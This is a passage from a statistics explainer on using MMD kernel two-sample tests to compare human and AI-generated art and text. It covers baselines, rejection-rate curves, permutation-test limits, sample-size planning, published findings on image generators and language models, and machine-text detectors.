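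This design is better replicated than one split per source because it gives a range of chance values. If a model's distance from the human texts exceeds the upper limit, it is larger than all but about 2.5% of the human distances. That standard is looser than a level of 0.01, and the researchers tested seven models in each register, which raises the chance of a false positive. An analyst could easily use a higher percentile.

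They also used the baseline to choose 600 texts per set. The average distance between human sets fell steeply as set size rose from 50 to 400 texts, then levelled off. Part of the remaining distance comes from the biased estimator. If two random human texts have an average similarity of 0.6, the bias alone is about 0.0013, or half the upper limit. The bias affects the comparisons with models in the same way, because those also use 600 texts per group and the same bandwidth.

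A baseline can mislead when its sample sizes differ from those in the real comparison. Hung (2026) makes this point in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* about the earth mover's distance, which political scientists use to compare the views of voters and politicians. Splitting one group in half gives a baseline for two small, equal samples, but the real comparison may involve a full sample and another of a different size.

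The biased squared MMD also depends on group size. When P = Q, its average is (1/m + 1/n)(1 − s) for groups of m and n items, where s is the average similarity. With s = 0.6, two halves of 100 student essays each give a baseline of 0.008. Comparing all 200 student essays with 200 from an identical source would give an average of only 0.004, so the baseline would be too strict. With only 20 essays from the other source, the average would be 0.022 by chance alone, so an ordinary result would look like a large difference against the baseline. Hung recommends a permutation test, which uses the actual group sizes. Matching the sizes when drawing the human subsets would also work.

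To choose the human sample they compared with the models, Nieth and colleagues generated 1,000 random subsets and kept the one closest to the full corpus on six summary measures of style. This makes the sample more representative than the random sets behind the baseline, so a model that wrote exactly like people would tend to have a lower distance than the baseline suggests. The effect is probably small, and it makes a false positive less likely.

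Their spoken corpus is a more serious constraint because it has only 1,200 texts, so two sets of 600 use all of them every time. The baseline then reflects different ways of dividing the same conversations and can't show how much a new set of conversations would vary. Random subsets, like random halves, also ignore links between texts. If some speakers appear in several conversations, or several news articles cover one event, dividing the corpus by speaker or event would probably give a wider baseline.

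Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use a different human baseline, comparing art movements with each other, and call the squared MMD between Impressionism and Realism, 0.027, a "noise floor". But that value includes a real difference between the two styles as well as noise. The noise floor comes from comparing split halves of a single style, and those values were close to zero.

### Adding positive controls

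A program that returned a p-value of 0.5 for every pair of samples would never fail a negative control, so the analyst also needs a positive control, a comparison between sources known to differ. Mukherjee and Chang compared different digits and different patent sections for this, and the test rejected the null hypothesis for every pair.

Those differences are easy to detect. A positive control is most informative when its difference is about as subtle as the one the analyst is looking for. In the art experiment, comparing Impressionism with Realism would have been a good positive control, since their squared MMD of 0.027 is far below the average of 0.837 between human art and Stable Diffusion in the same analysis.

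The analyst can also create a difference of a chosen size. After splitting the student essays in half, the school could replace a random 10% of one half with model essays. If the kernel and bandwidth stay fixed, replacing a fraction ε of the essays multiplies the true squared MMD between the two sources by ε². A squared MMD of 0.235 between students and the model would fall to 0.059 with 50% of that half replaced, and to 0.002 with 10% replaced. The school could repeat the test at several fractions using the same set of essays, with zero as the negative control and the other fractions as positive controls, whose differences are harder to detect as the fraction shrinks.

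## What does a rejection-rate curve show about sample size?

The school could also keep the difference between the two sources fixed and vary the number of essays. A rejection-rate curve shows the share of repeated tests that reject the null hypothesis for each number of items per group. When the sources differ, that share is the test's power, so the curve shows how many items are needed to detect that difference reliably.

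### How to build the curve

1. Start with a large pool of items from each source, such as 1,000 images of 4s and 1,000 of 9s.
2. Draw n items at random from each pool.
3. Run the whole test on them, including the bandwidth and all the shuffles, and record whether it rejects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 100 or 500 times. The share of rejections is one point on the curve.
5. Do the same for other values of n.
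6. Find the smallest n at which the share passes a target. Mukherjee and Chang use 95%.

*Efficient and flexible simulation-based sample size determination for clinical trials* (2019) describes how clinical trial planners choose sample sizes in much the same way when no formula covers their design.

The sample size that a rejection-rate curve suggests depends partly on which sizes the analyst tries. Mukherjee and Chang's 2025 program tests 10, 12, 16 and 24 items but none in between, and reports the first size with a rejection rate above 95%. A comparison that needed 13 items would therefore appear to need 16.

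### Power is not confidence

The 95% line is a target for power. If a comparison of 4s and 9s reaches it at six images per group, about 95 of every 100 such experiments would detect the difference. The abstract of the 2025 paper says the method distinguishes digits "with 95% confidence", but confidence normally refers to the false-positive rate, so a test at a level of 0.01 corresponds to 99% confidence whatever the sample size. The 2026 paper correctly calls the figure statistical power.

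The chance that a given rejection is right depends on how often the sources differ, as well as on the test's level and power, so 95% power does not mean a 95% chance that a rejection is right. Suppose a copyright office runs 1,000 comparisons at a level of 0.01 and with 95% power, but the sources differ in only ten of them. The test will reject in nine or ten of those, and also in about ten of the other 990, so about half of the rejections will be wrong. If the sources differed in 500 of the comparisons, about 99% of the rejections would be right.

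### The curves for digits and patents

| Comparison | Squared MMD | Items per group to pass 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 8 (2025) | Not given | 5 |
| Four other pairs of digits (2025) | 0.66 for 3 and 5 | 6 |
| Five pairs of digits (2026) | 0.81 to 1.22 across all pairs | 6 |
| Patents: chemistry and electricity | 0.72 | 7 |
| Patents: human necessities and electricity | 0.45 | 8 |
| Patents: human necessities and chemistry | 0.37 | 15 |

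The 8 is an inference, because Mukherjee and Chang give a range of 8 to 15 for the last two comparisons together and 15 for the last one.

In the patent results, pairs with smaller distances need more abstracts, as expected. Human necessities and chemistry are probably the closest pair because the human necessities section includes medicines, many of which are also chemical inventions. Squared MMD falls by less than a fifth between the last two rows, but the number of abstracts needed nearly doubles. Power also depends on how much the items vary, so squared MMD alone can't predict the required sample size.

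In 2026, the rejection rate passes 95% at six images for all five digit pairs, although 0 and 1 look nothing alike and people often confuse 4 and 9. This is partly because LeNet-5 separates all the pairs well, and partly because the procedure can hardly reject with fewer than six images, however different the digits are.

### Why the curve can't rise before five or six items

The smallest p-value a permutation test can produce depends on the number of ways to split the pooled items. Ten items, for example, can be split into two labeled groups of five in 252 ways. As in the earlier four-point example, swapping the two groups' labels gives another split with the same statistic. Phipson and Smyth point out that this happens with any symmetric statistic when the groups are equal in size. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2 divided by the number of splits.

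The table applies this to the 2026 procedure, which uses 500 random shuffles and a level of 0.01. The figures come from counting splits and do not appear in either paper. The last column assumes the two groups are perfectly separated, so the original split gives a higher squared MMD than any other except its mirror image.

| Items per group | Number of splits | Smallest possible p-value | Highest possible rejection rate |
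|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | 64% |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 | 99.5% |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 | Over 99.9% |

With four items per group, a test that tried every split could never reject at this level. The 0.1% rejection rate comes from using random shuffles, which occasionally underestimate the p-value.

With five items, the exact p-value of 0.0079 is low enough to reject, but the test with 500 random shuffles rejects only about 64% of the time. Each shuffle has a 0.79% chance of reproducing the original split or its mirror image, so about four of the 500 do so on average. If b shuffles do so, the p-value is (b + 1)/501, and the test rejects only if b is four or less. With six items, the average b falls to about one and the test almost always rejects.

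The six digits found to be enough are therefore close to the minimum this procedure allows. This result shows that the encoder separates the digits very well, but not exactly how well or which pairs are harder to separate. Rejection rates on raw pixels are more informative because they are below the maximum of 1, ranging from 0.08 to 0.93 at six images. At a significance level of 0.05, the minimum would drop to four images with the same digits and encoder.

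Trying every split would remove the loss at five items per group. There are only 126 distinct splits, so this would also take less computing than 500 random shuffles. SciPy, a widely used Python library, tries every split when the requested number of shuffles is at least the number possible. Its default of 9,999 is enough for groups of up to seven items each.

The number of shuffles also limits the rejection rate. With 500 shuffles, a test at a level of 0.001 cannot reject at any sample size. *Moment based gene set tests* (2014) cites a rule of thumb that a reliable p-value needs at least ten shuffled values more extreme than the observed one, which means about 1,000 shuffles for a p-value of 0.01.

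Splits into unequal groups have no mirror images, so a test with unequal groups can reach a low p-value with fewer items in total. Four items against five give 126 splits and a smallest p-value of 0.0079, the same as five against five. Two paintings against 14 generated images give 120 splits, enough to reject at 0.01. This could help if only a few human works survive, but with two paintings the test would detect only an enormous difference, and two paintings give almost no information about how varied the painter's work was.

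### Rejection rates above the ceiling

Two of the published rejection rates are too high to fit this arithmetic. With the 2025 paper's 1,000 shuffles and uncorrected p-value, perfectly separated groups of five should produce a rejection about 72% of the time, yet the rate for 2s and 8s was above 95%. In the 2026 results, the linear kernel rejected in 86% of trials for 0s and 7s at five images per group, where the expected rate is at most 64%. With 100 trials, chance can't plausibly explain either gap.

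Rounding probably causes some ties to go uncounted. The 2025 program recomputes squared MMD from scratch after each shuffle. When a shuffle reproduces the original split, the program usually adds the same similarities in a different order, so the total can differ in its last digits. If the total is slightly lower than the original value, the program doesn't count the tie. If half the ties went uncounted, the ceilings would rise to about 99% for the 2025 procedure and 95% for the 2026 one.

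Missing ties does no harm with five items per group, because the exact p-value is below 0.01 anyway. With four, it could cause false positives. The original split has the highest value by chance in one comparison out of 35, and a program that missed enough ties would reject each time this happened, giving a false-positive rate of up to 2.9%. Treating values within a tiny margin of each other as equal prevents this error.

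Rounding also weakens the earlier evidence that a linear kernel is better than a Gaussian one for digits, because the two kernels may have lost different numbers of ties.

### How precise each point is

Each point on the curve is the proportion of N trials in which the test rejected, so its standard error is √(r(1 − r)/N), where r is the true rejection rate. When r is 95%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 100 trials and 1.0 with 500. It is largest when r is 50%, at 5 points with 100 trials.

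*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) recommends choosing the number of trials based on the precision required. Estimating a rate near 95% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 1,900 trials, and a rate near 50% takes 10,000. Of 87 published simulation studies that reported their number of trials, only four justified it.

The formula fails at the top of the curve. If the test rejects in all 100 trials, the formula gives an error of zero, although the true rate could easily be 98%. The Wilson interval, which *Global Testing of Gaussian Means by Combining Marginal and Conditional Evidence* (2026) uses for simulated rejection rates, avoids this problem. For 100 rejections out of 100, the 95% interval runs from 96% to 100%. For 96 out of 100, the lowest count that passes the line, it runs from 90% to 98%.

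Sampling error can move the crossing point. With 100 trials, a sample size with a true power of 93% will appear to pass 95% about 16% of the time, and one with a true power of 97% will fall short about 18% of the time. With 500 trials, the first error rate drops to about 3%. Choosing the first size that passes also biases the estimate towards small samples, because each size just below the true crossing can pass by luck. Separate intervals for each sample size don't account for this bias. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (2026) similarly cautions that the intervals for its own simulations apply to one result at a time.

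A stricter rule requires the lower end of the interval to reach the target. *StatClaim* (2026), which describes software for checking study designs, uses this rule with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are slightly wider than Wilson's. If the interval falls short, the software leaves the question undecided. With a target of 95%, a sample size would need 485 rejections in 500 trials to pass, or 100 rejections in 100 trials.

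### Drawing repeatedly from one pool

The formula treats the trials as independent, but they all draw from the same pools. MNIST's test set has about 1,000 images of each digit, so 500 trials with six images per group use each image about three times. Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of the power for these pools, but it can't correct for a pool that is unrepresentative of its source. If the 1,000 chemistry abstracts included unusually few medicines, all 500 trials would make chemistry look further from human necessities than it is.

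This matters little when the pool is a large random sample and n is small, as it was for the digits, but it matters more when n is close to the size of the pool. If an analyst draws 200 pictures from a pool of 250, any two trials share 160 pictures on average. The trials then tend to agree, and the curve can jump from near 0% to near 100% because of which 250 pictures are in the pool. To see how much the pool matters, the analyst can divide the data into several separate pools and draw a curve for each.

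### Adding a same-source curve

The analyst can also run the split-half control at every sample size and plot its rejection rate on the same axes. This curve should stay at or below the significance level while the power curve rises.

The false-positive rate will be below the test's level at the smallest sample sizes. *Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing* (2025) explains that a permutation test rejects too rarely when ties are possible or when its level isn't one of the p-values it can produce. At a level of 0.01, a test that tries every split has a false-positive rate of zero with three or four items per group, 0.79% with five and 0.87% with six. A rate well above zero with four items per group would reveal the rounding error.

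The shape of the curve helps diagnose other faults. A wrong p-value formula raises the false-positive rate by a similar amount at most sample sizes. If the program introduces a difference between the groups, for example by processing them separately, the curve usually rises with n, because larger samples make any consistent difference easier to detect.

In each trial, the analyst should draw 2n items from the whole pool and then divide them at random into two groups. Running the 2025 program on a pair such as 3 and 3 would instead draw the two groups separately, so the same image can land in both. This overlap is rare with six images out of 1,000. With 100 images out of 250, the groups would share 40 images on average, and the test would hardly ever reject. It is also a mistake to split the pool once and draw every trial from the same two halves, because the halves differ slightly by chance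 and every trial would repeat that difference.

At a true rate of 1%, 500 trials should give about five rejections, and anywhere from one to ten would be unsurprising. *StatClaim* requires the upper end of the interval to be no higher than the level. This is too strict for a permutation test whose false-positive rate almost equals its level, because with 500 trials the test would pass only if it never rejected.

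### Planning a sample size from pilot data

Six images are enough for digits because the digits differ so much. The school's essays may differ far less, so the school needs its own rejection-rate curve.

1. **Settle the test first.** Choose the encoder, kernel, level and target power, and check that the smallest possible p-value is comfortably below the level.

2. **Collect a pilot sample,** such as 100 student essays and 100 model essays, and keep it out of the final test. Otherwise a chance difference in the pilot could persuade the school that a small sample is enough and then help to produce the rejection.

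3. **Draw both curves from the pilot,** with at least 500 trials per point and sizes up to about 50 per group. If the power curve reaches the target, choose the smallest size at which the lower end of the interval is above it, provided that all the larger sizes pass too. Then add a margin, because the pilot may overstate the difference.

4. **If the curve stays too low, extrapolate.** The test's threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the true squared MMD stays the same. Suppose the pilot of 100 essays per group has a threshold of 0.003 and an estimated squared MMD of 0.002. The two would be equal at 100 × 0.003/0.002, or 150 essays per group, which gives a power of roughly 50%. Reaching 95% takes two to three times as many, or about 300 to 500. That factor comes from working out the power of a linear kernel against a difference in means. It is about three when the embeddings vary in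 a single direction and two when they vary equally in 50.

5. **Repeat the calculation with a smaller difference.** The pilot estimate is noisy, and if the true squared MMD were 0.001, all of these sample sizes would double. Ideally, the school would plan for the smallest difference it cares about instead of the one it happened to observe.

6. **Collect the planned number of essays and run the test once.** Testing after every new batch and stopping at the first rejection would raise the false-positive rate.

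A theoretical result supports the extrapolation. In *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, Gerber, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove that for a related kernel test, a sample size inversely proportional to squared MMD is sufficient. This sample size also grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α here is the combined probability of a false positive and a missed difference. Cutting α from 10% to 1% therefore doubles the sample size in their bound. The bound includes an unspecified constant, so it can't replace the pilot.

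Extending the curve by drawing essays from the pilot with replacement, so that 100 essays stand in for 400, treats every chance difference between the two pilot samples as real. If both samples came from identical sources, with an average similarity of 0.6 between essays, they would appear to have a squared MMD of about 0.008, four times the estimate in the example. The curve would then climb towards 100% even though there was no difference to detect.

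Extra generated items can only partly make up for a shortage of human ones. When P = Q, the noise in squared MMD is proportional to 1/m + 1/n for groups of m and n items. With 50 human works, going from 50 generated works to 200 cuts the noise by 37.5%. An unlimited number would only halve it, the same as having 100 works in each group.

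## What have these tests found in AI-generated art and text?

Studies have found differences between human and AI-generated paintings, news stories, conversations and exam-style answers, often using small samples. The causes of these differences are harder to establish, because the measured distance also depends on the prompts, the image resolution and how varied each source is.

### Human art and two early generators

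The table gives the results of Mukherjee and Chang's 2025 comparison, which pooled all ten styles in AI-ArtBench. The last column shows how many pictures per group the test needed to detect a difference in more than 95% of trials.

| Comparison | Squared MMD | Pictures per group |
|---|---|---|
| Human art and Latent Diffusion | 0.081 | 10 |
| Human art and Stable Diffusion | 0.113 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion | 0.144 | 7 to 10 |

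The test rejected the null hypothesis in all three comparisons. Squared MMDs between random halves of a single source ranged from −0.0001 to 0.0005, so the distances in the table are more than a hundred times larger than chance would typically produce.

The two generators are further from each other than either is from human art, although the paper's closing remarks contradict its results by describing this distance as the smaller one. If both generators differed from human art in the same way and only the amount varied, the squared distance between them would be about 0.003. If their differences from human art had nothing in common, it would be the sum of their squared distances from human art, 0.193. The actual value, 0.144, is much closer to the second case. The calculation is rough because the bandwidth changes slightly with each pair, but it suggests that these generators share little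 that could be called an "AI look".

Resolution may explain part of this pattern, because the Stable Diffusion pictures are larger than the others. Both of the larger distances involve Stable Diffusion. The smallest distance is between the two sources with the same resolution.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) compared human and AI-generated art style by style, and the test found a statistically significant difference in all ten styles for both generators. The average squared MMD was 0.837 for Stable Diffusion and 0.775 for Latent Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion, the values ranged from 0.788 for Art Nouveau to 0.876 for Expressionism. Mukherjee and Chang interpret this ranking as a sign that generators come closer to human art in styles with stricter conventions of composition. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because UMAP had probably already separated human from AI-generated art in every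 style, leaving little room for the values to differ.

With Stable Diffusion, most styles needed six pictures per group to pass 95%, and all passed with seven. With Latent Diffusion, the styles needed six to ten. As with the digits, someone who has only a handful of pictures could not repeat the UMAP step. For them, the 2025 figures of seven and ten are a better guide, because those tests used the CLIP embeddings directly.

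### Five generators from 2021 to 2025

Mukherjee and Chang also asked whether newer generators make pictures closer to human art. They chose five models that they regard as one line of development, so that differences between companies' designs would not obscure the trend. The table gives the squared MMD between each model's pictures and human art, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets. The bootstrap recalculates the distance many times on pictures drawn with replacement from the original samples.

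| Generator | All styles pooled | Average within styles | Monet's *Water Lilies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion (December 2021) | 0.078 (0.076–0.084) | 0.16 | 0.181 (0.171–0.200) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (August 2022) | 0.125 (0.121–0.133) | 0.23 | 0.375 (0.359–0.399) |
| Stable Diffusion XL (July 2023) | 0.126 (0.123–0.132) | 0.24 | 0.396 (0.381–0.415) |
| FLUX (August 2024) | 0.167 (0.164–0.174) | 0.29 | 0.545 (0.535–0.559) |
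| FLUX-Krea (July 2025) | 0.169 (0.162–0.179) | 0.30 | 0.501 (0.490–0.516) |

The pooled distance more than doubled over the period, and the test rejected the null hypothesis for every model. For the two oldest generators, the pooled values are close to the 2025 paper's values of 0.081 and 0.113. This is good evidence that the trend analysis also used the full CLIP embeddings without UMAP, so its distances are easier to interpret than the 0.837 value.

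The pooled values rise in two steps, from Latent Diffusion to Stable Diffusion and from Stable Diffusion XL to FLUX, although Mukherjee and Chang describe a steady increase. The first step coincides with the change in resolution. The first two sets of pictures came with AI-ArtBench, whose prompts were based on individual human works, while the researchers generated the newer pictures from their own prompts for each style. The distance barely changed between Stable Diffusion and Stable Diffusion XL, where the prompts changed, so the new prompts may have had little effect, or they could have hidden a real increase or decrease.

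The distances within styles are about twice the pooled ones. Mukherjee and Chang attribute this to smaller samples, but sample size doesn't change the average of an unbiased estimate. A better explanation is that pooling lets some differences cancel. If a generator makes Baroque pictures too bright and Impressionist pictures too dark, each style differs from its human counterpart, but the average brightness over both may be right. With a fixed kernel and equal numbers of pictures per style, the pooled squared MMD can never exceed the average squared MMD within styles, and the two are equal only if the difference is the same in every style. The pooled comparison also has a wider bandwidth, which probably lowers its value further.

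One possible reason that better generators are further from human art is that they improved at making images in general but got worse at imitating paintings. The researchers observed that Latent Diffusion and the first Stable Diffusion made visible errors, such as blocky textures, while Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX avoided these but tended to produce pictures that looked like photographs or 3D renders. This can't be the whole explanation, because FLUX-Krea, a version of FLUX tuned to look more artistic, has the same pooled distance as FLUX to within sampling error, even though the researchers judged that it recovered much of the painterly style.

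### Monet's water lilies

The ten-style comparison mixes work by many artists, so Mukherjee and Chang repeated it with Monet's *Water Lilies*. Each generator produced 200 pictures from the prompt "an oil painting of water lilies in the style of Claude Monet."

The distance from Monet tripled, from 0.181 for Latent Diffusion to 0.545 for FLUX, then fell to 0.501 for FLUX-Krea. The intervals for FLUX and FLUX-Krea don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling the pictures. Mukherjee and Chang think training on carefully chosen images brought FLUX-Krea closer to Monet's style. That is plausible, but it rests on one model and one prompt, and FLUX-Krea is still further from Monet than Stable Diffusion XL is.

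Much of the rise could come from a lack of variety in the generated pictures. They all came from the same short prompt, whereas Monet's paintings differ in light and viewpoint. A model that follows prompts more consistently will tend to produce 200 similar pictures, which raises squared MMD even if each picture is a convincing Monet.

A lack of variety alone can produce a large MMD. Suppose the average similarity between two Monet paintings is 0.6, and a program picks one Monet at random and repaints it 200 times with tiny changes. The average similarity is almost 1 within the program's output and about 0.6 between that output and Monet's work. The squared MMD is then about 0.6 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4, which is higher than the value for Stable Diffusion, even though every picture is a near-copy of a real Monet.

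Reporting the three average similarities separately would help settle this. If similarity within the generated group rose from one model to the next while similarity to Monet stayed the same, the newer models would simply be more repetitive. The researchers could also have varied the prompt, for example asking for the Japanese bridge in one picture and the pond at dusk in another.

The Monet distances are mostly larger than those within styles, but this doesn't mean that generators imitate Monet worse than they imitate art in general. Pictures of one subject by one artist lie closer together than pictures from a whole movement, so the median bandwidth is narrower and a gap of the same size produces a larger distance.

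### Seven language models in five registers

Nieth and colleagues studied seven open models released in 2024 and 2025: Apertus (70 billion parameters), Llama (8 and 70 billion), Qwen 3 (8 and 32 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion). They used only human texts from before ChatGPT's release, to keep machine-written text out of the human samples.

Each generated text had its own prompt, which used information about one of the human texts but none of its wording. For news, the model received a one-sentence summary of a BBC article and wrote the opening of an article. For conversation, it received details such as the speakers' ages, occupations, relationship, location and topics. The two samples therefore have matching topics, so topic alone is unlikely to explain a difference in grammar.

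Text from all seven models was further from the human sample in every register than two human samples typically are from each other, as measured by Biber's 67 grammatical counts. The models' distances were so far above the upper limit of the human range, about 0.0025, that this range is too narrow to see in the paper's charts.

Nieth and colleagues didn't run a permutation test, so there are no p-values, but with gaps this large a test would almost certainly reject.

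The table shows how the registers differ. The accuracy column gives the share of new texts that the logistic regression on these features classified correctly.

| Register | Human texts | Closest model | Classifier accuracy | Variety of generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcribed British speech | Qwen | 98.8% | Higher than human |
| News | BBC articles | Qwen | 95.4% | Mostly lower |
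| Academic writing | Introductions to language-technology papers | Apertus | 95.1% | Mostly lower |
| Stories | Replies to writing prompts on Reddit | Qwen | 92.3% | Mostly lower |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Apertus | 92.0% | Mostly lower |

Conversation was the hardest register for the models to imitate. Relative to the human range, the models' distances were many times larger for conversation than for wikiHow articles. In Biber's terms, the generated conversations were less "involved", meaning they had fewer features typical of personal, interactive speech and more typical of informational writing. This seems unsurprising for models trained mainly on written text.

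In every register, all the models used longer words than people did, and nearly all used more nominalisations, more adjectives before nouns and fewer past-tense verbs. Other differences were specific to one register. In conversation, for instance, the models overused constructions such as "the person to whom I spoke", which few people say aloud.

The last column of the table is the sum of the variances of the 67 features. In four of the five registers, the models' grammar generally varied less than people's, although Apertus and the smaller Llama matched human variety in academic writing. A test with a median-bandwidth kernel can easily miss a difference in variance in high dimensions, but here the average feature values differed too.

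Larger models weren't consistently closer to human writing. The two Qwen models did well in most registers, although Apertus and the larger Llama have more than twice as many parameters as the larger Qwen. Models from the same family tended to resemble one another even when they differed greatly in size.

Nieth and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may make its style less like human writing. Apertus was tuned on about 4 million instruction examples and the larger Llama on over 10 million, and Apertus was closer to human texts in every register except conversation. But the models also differ in their training data and methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Comparing the same model before and after instruction tuning would be a much stronger test.

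The researchers checked whether the prompts could explain the results. Four rewordings of the conversation prompt changed the distances but not the ranking of the models, and the distances from different versions had correlations of at least 0.985. Adding one to three human texts as examples usually reduced the distances only slightly. The main exception was the smaller Llama, whose distance fell sharply for stories and news. Even with examples, no model came within the human range. The tested models are well behind the best current ones, so the results provide little evidence about how closely the best ones can imitate human grammar.

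### Testing whether a text is closer to human or machine writing

A two-sample test can serve as a detector for a single document by comparing the document's sentences with a collection of human sentences. If the test rejects, the detector labels the document machine-written. Zhang and colleagues used their MMD-MP kernels this way.

Song, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection* that this approach labels too many human-written texts as machine-generated. They attribute this to the method's assumption that the human and machine distributions don't overlap, when in practice they often do.

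The null hypothesis is that the document comes from the same distribution as the reference texts. If the references are answers to online questions and the document is a student's poem, the distributions differ, so the test should reject the null hypothesis. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that a machine wrote the poem.

The relative test uses two reference samples, one human and one machine-written, and asks which is closer to the document. Its null hypothesis is that the document is at least as close to the human sample:

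MMD(human, document) ≤ MMD(machine, document)

The detector labels the document as machine-written only if the test rejects this. The test statistic is the difference between the two squared MMDs. Similarities between the document's own sentences appear in both and cancel, which leaves

(A<sub>H</sub> − 2C<sub>H</sub>) − (A<sub>M</sub> − 2C<sub>M</sub>)

Here A<sub>H</sub> and A<sub>M</sub> are the average similarities within the human and machine samples, and C<sub>H</sub> and C<sub>M</sub> are the average similarities of those samples to the document. Dividing this difference by its estimated standard deviation gives a value that is approximately normal in large samples, so the test doesn't require shuffling labels. Bounliphone and colleagues developed the method in 2016 to choose between generative models.

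Song and colleagues trained a deep kernel on HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions. They took the features from a neural network that OpenAI had trained to recognise text by GPT-2. They then tested 512-token passages from HC3 and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with answers by people, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table shows how often each method labelled human passages as machine-written at a significance level of 0.05.

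| Method | HC3 | TruthfulQA, ChatGPT experiment | TruthfulQA, GPT-4 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test, human reference | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Two-sample test, machine reference | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Two-sample tests with both references | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Relative test, Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Relative test, Gaussian kernel, bandwidth of 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
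| Relative test, trained kernel | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two-sample tests in the table also use the trained kernel. With a machine reference, the detector labels a passage as human if the test rejects, so it mislabels human text as machine-written when the test misses a difference. With both human and machine references, the detector uses the result of the test with the smaller p-value.

The results support the criticism of the two-sample test. With a human reference, it mislabeled human answers as machine-written 10% of the time, but nearly 90% of the time when the answers came from a new source. The relative test with a trained kernel correctly classified every human and machine-written passage.

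But using a relative test isn't enough, because with a Gaussian kernel it still flags at least half of the human passages as machine-written. On HC3, the median-bandwidth version gives a randomly chosen machine-written passage a higher score than a randomly chosen human one 99% of the time. The kernel evidently detects the difference between the sources, but the cut-off of p = 0.05 is in the wrong place.

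The false-accusation rates of zero are also imprecise. Each experiment used 50 human passages, so a true rate of up to 5.8% would be compatible with finding no false accusations. Some of these figures are also very unstable. The two TruthfulQA experiments drew their human answers from the same set, yet the rate for the machine-reference test was 0.17 in one and 0.83 in the other.

The passages also differ from student essays. Song and colleagues shuffled each data set and took the first 512 tokens, so a passage can contain answers by several people to unrelated questions. An essay has one author and one topic, and its sentences are far from independent. In a small trial closer to the school's problem, GPT-4o rewrote five human essays. The relative test's scores for the originals and the rewritten versions were closer together than in the main experiments. Song and colleagues still found a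 threshold that worked acceptably, but five essays are too few to estimate an error rate.

The main task may also have been fairly easy. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two related language models, made no errors on the 512-token passages when set to avoid labeling human text as machine-written. But it detected none of the 256-token GPT-4 passages, while the relative test detected all of them.

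The relative test only requires the school to assume that a student's own essay is at least as close to the human references as to the machine-written ones, which is a weaker assumption than that it resembles the human references. This could still fail if the student had learned to write in the tidy style common in language models' output. The test might then flag the essay as machine-written, no matter how low the school set the significance level.

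### Where a nearest-neighbour test beats MMD

Zakharov and colleagues proposed ASK-NN in July 2026 as an alternative to MMD. ASK-NN pools a reference sample with a second sample, called the query, and counts the reference items whose nearest neighbour is another reference item. If each sample has 250 items and the sources don't differ, the expected count is about 125. A much higher count suggests that the two samples occupy different regions.

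A simulation compared the tests on normal distributions in 2 to 2,500 dimensions, with 250 items per sample and a significance level of 0.05. The MMD test used a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth and shuffled the sample labels to assess significance. When the means differed, MMD and a classical test of means had the most power. When the query sample had a larger variance, ASK-NN did best and MMD came second. An older nearest-neighbour test, which counts matches in both samples, lost almost all its power in high dimensions.

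This last result arises because, in high dimensions, items in both samples are closer to the tighter sample's items than to the spread-out ones. Nearly every item therefore has its nearest neighbour in the tighter sample. Matches within that sample double, matches within the other fall to almost zero, and the total stays about the same. ASK-NN avoids this cancellation by counting matches within only one sample.

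This works only if the reference is the less varied sample, as it was in all these experiments. If human texts were the reference and a model's texts were less varied, most human texts would have a generated text as their nearest neighbour. The count would fall below its expected value. Because ASK-NN rejects only when the count is high, it would tend to miss the loss of variety that Nieth and colleagues found in four registers. Using the generated texts as the reference would solve this, if the analyst chose to do so before seeing the result.

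Zakharov and colleagues compared human-written abstracts with abstracts by GPT-4, using embeddings from a multilingual sentence encoder. Most of the tests they tried, including versions of ASK-NN, detected the difference reliably at moderate sample sizes, so this comparison gives no strong reason to prefer ASK-NN to MMD. ASK-NN's formula for p-values did not keep false positives at the intended level on these embeddings. Shuffling the labels fixed this but took more computation.

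Researchers have also used these tests to look for signs of made-up answers in a model's internal states. The score is the probability that a made-up answer ranks above a sound one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and data set | MMD | ASK-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, web search questions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, news summaries | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B, conversational questions | 0.73 | 0.69 |
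| LLaMA-2-7B, web search questions | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, news summaries | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, conversational questions | 0.68 | 0.78 |

ASK-NN scored higher in five of the six cases, but most of the gaps are no larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.07, and only the last is clearly larger. *MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) also uses MMD to find made-up answers. It compares a model's outputs at different levels of randomness and uses no human sample.

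ASK-NN is more practical than MMD for large data sets. In timing tests with up to 32,768 items, its running time grew more slowly, and MMD ran out of graphics memory sooner.

### How the studies were set up

The table lists the settings behind the main comparisons of human and generated work.

| Study | Features | Kernel and bandwidth | Sample size | Calibration check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and Chang, 2025, pooled art | CLIP, 1,024 numbers | Gaussian, median | 400 per group | 3 split-half controls, none rejected |
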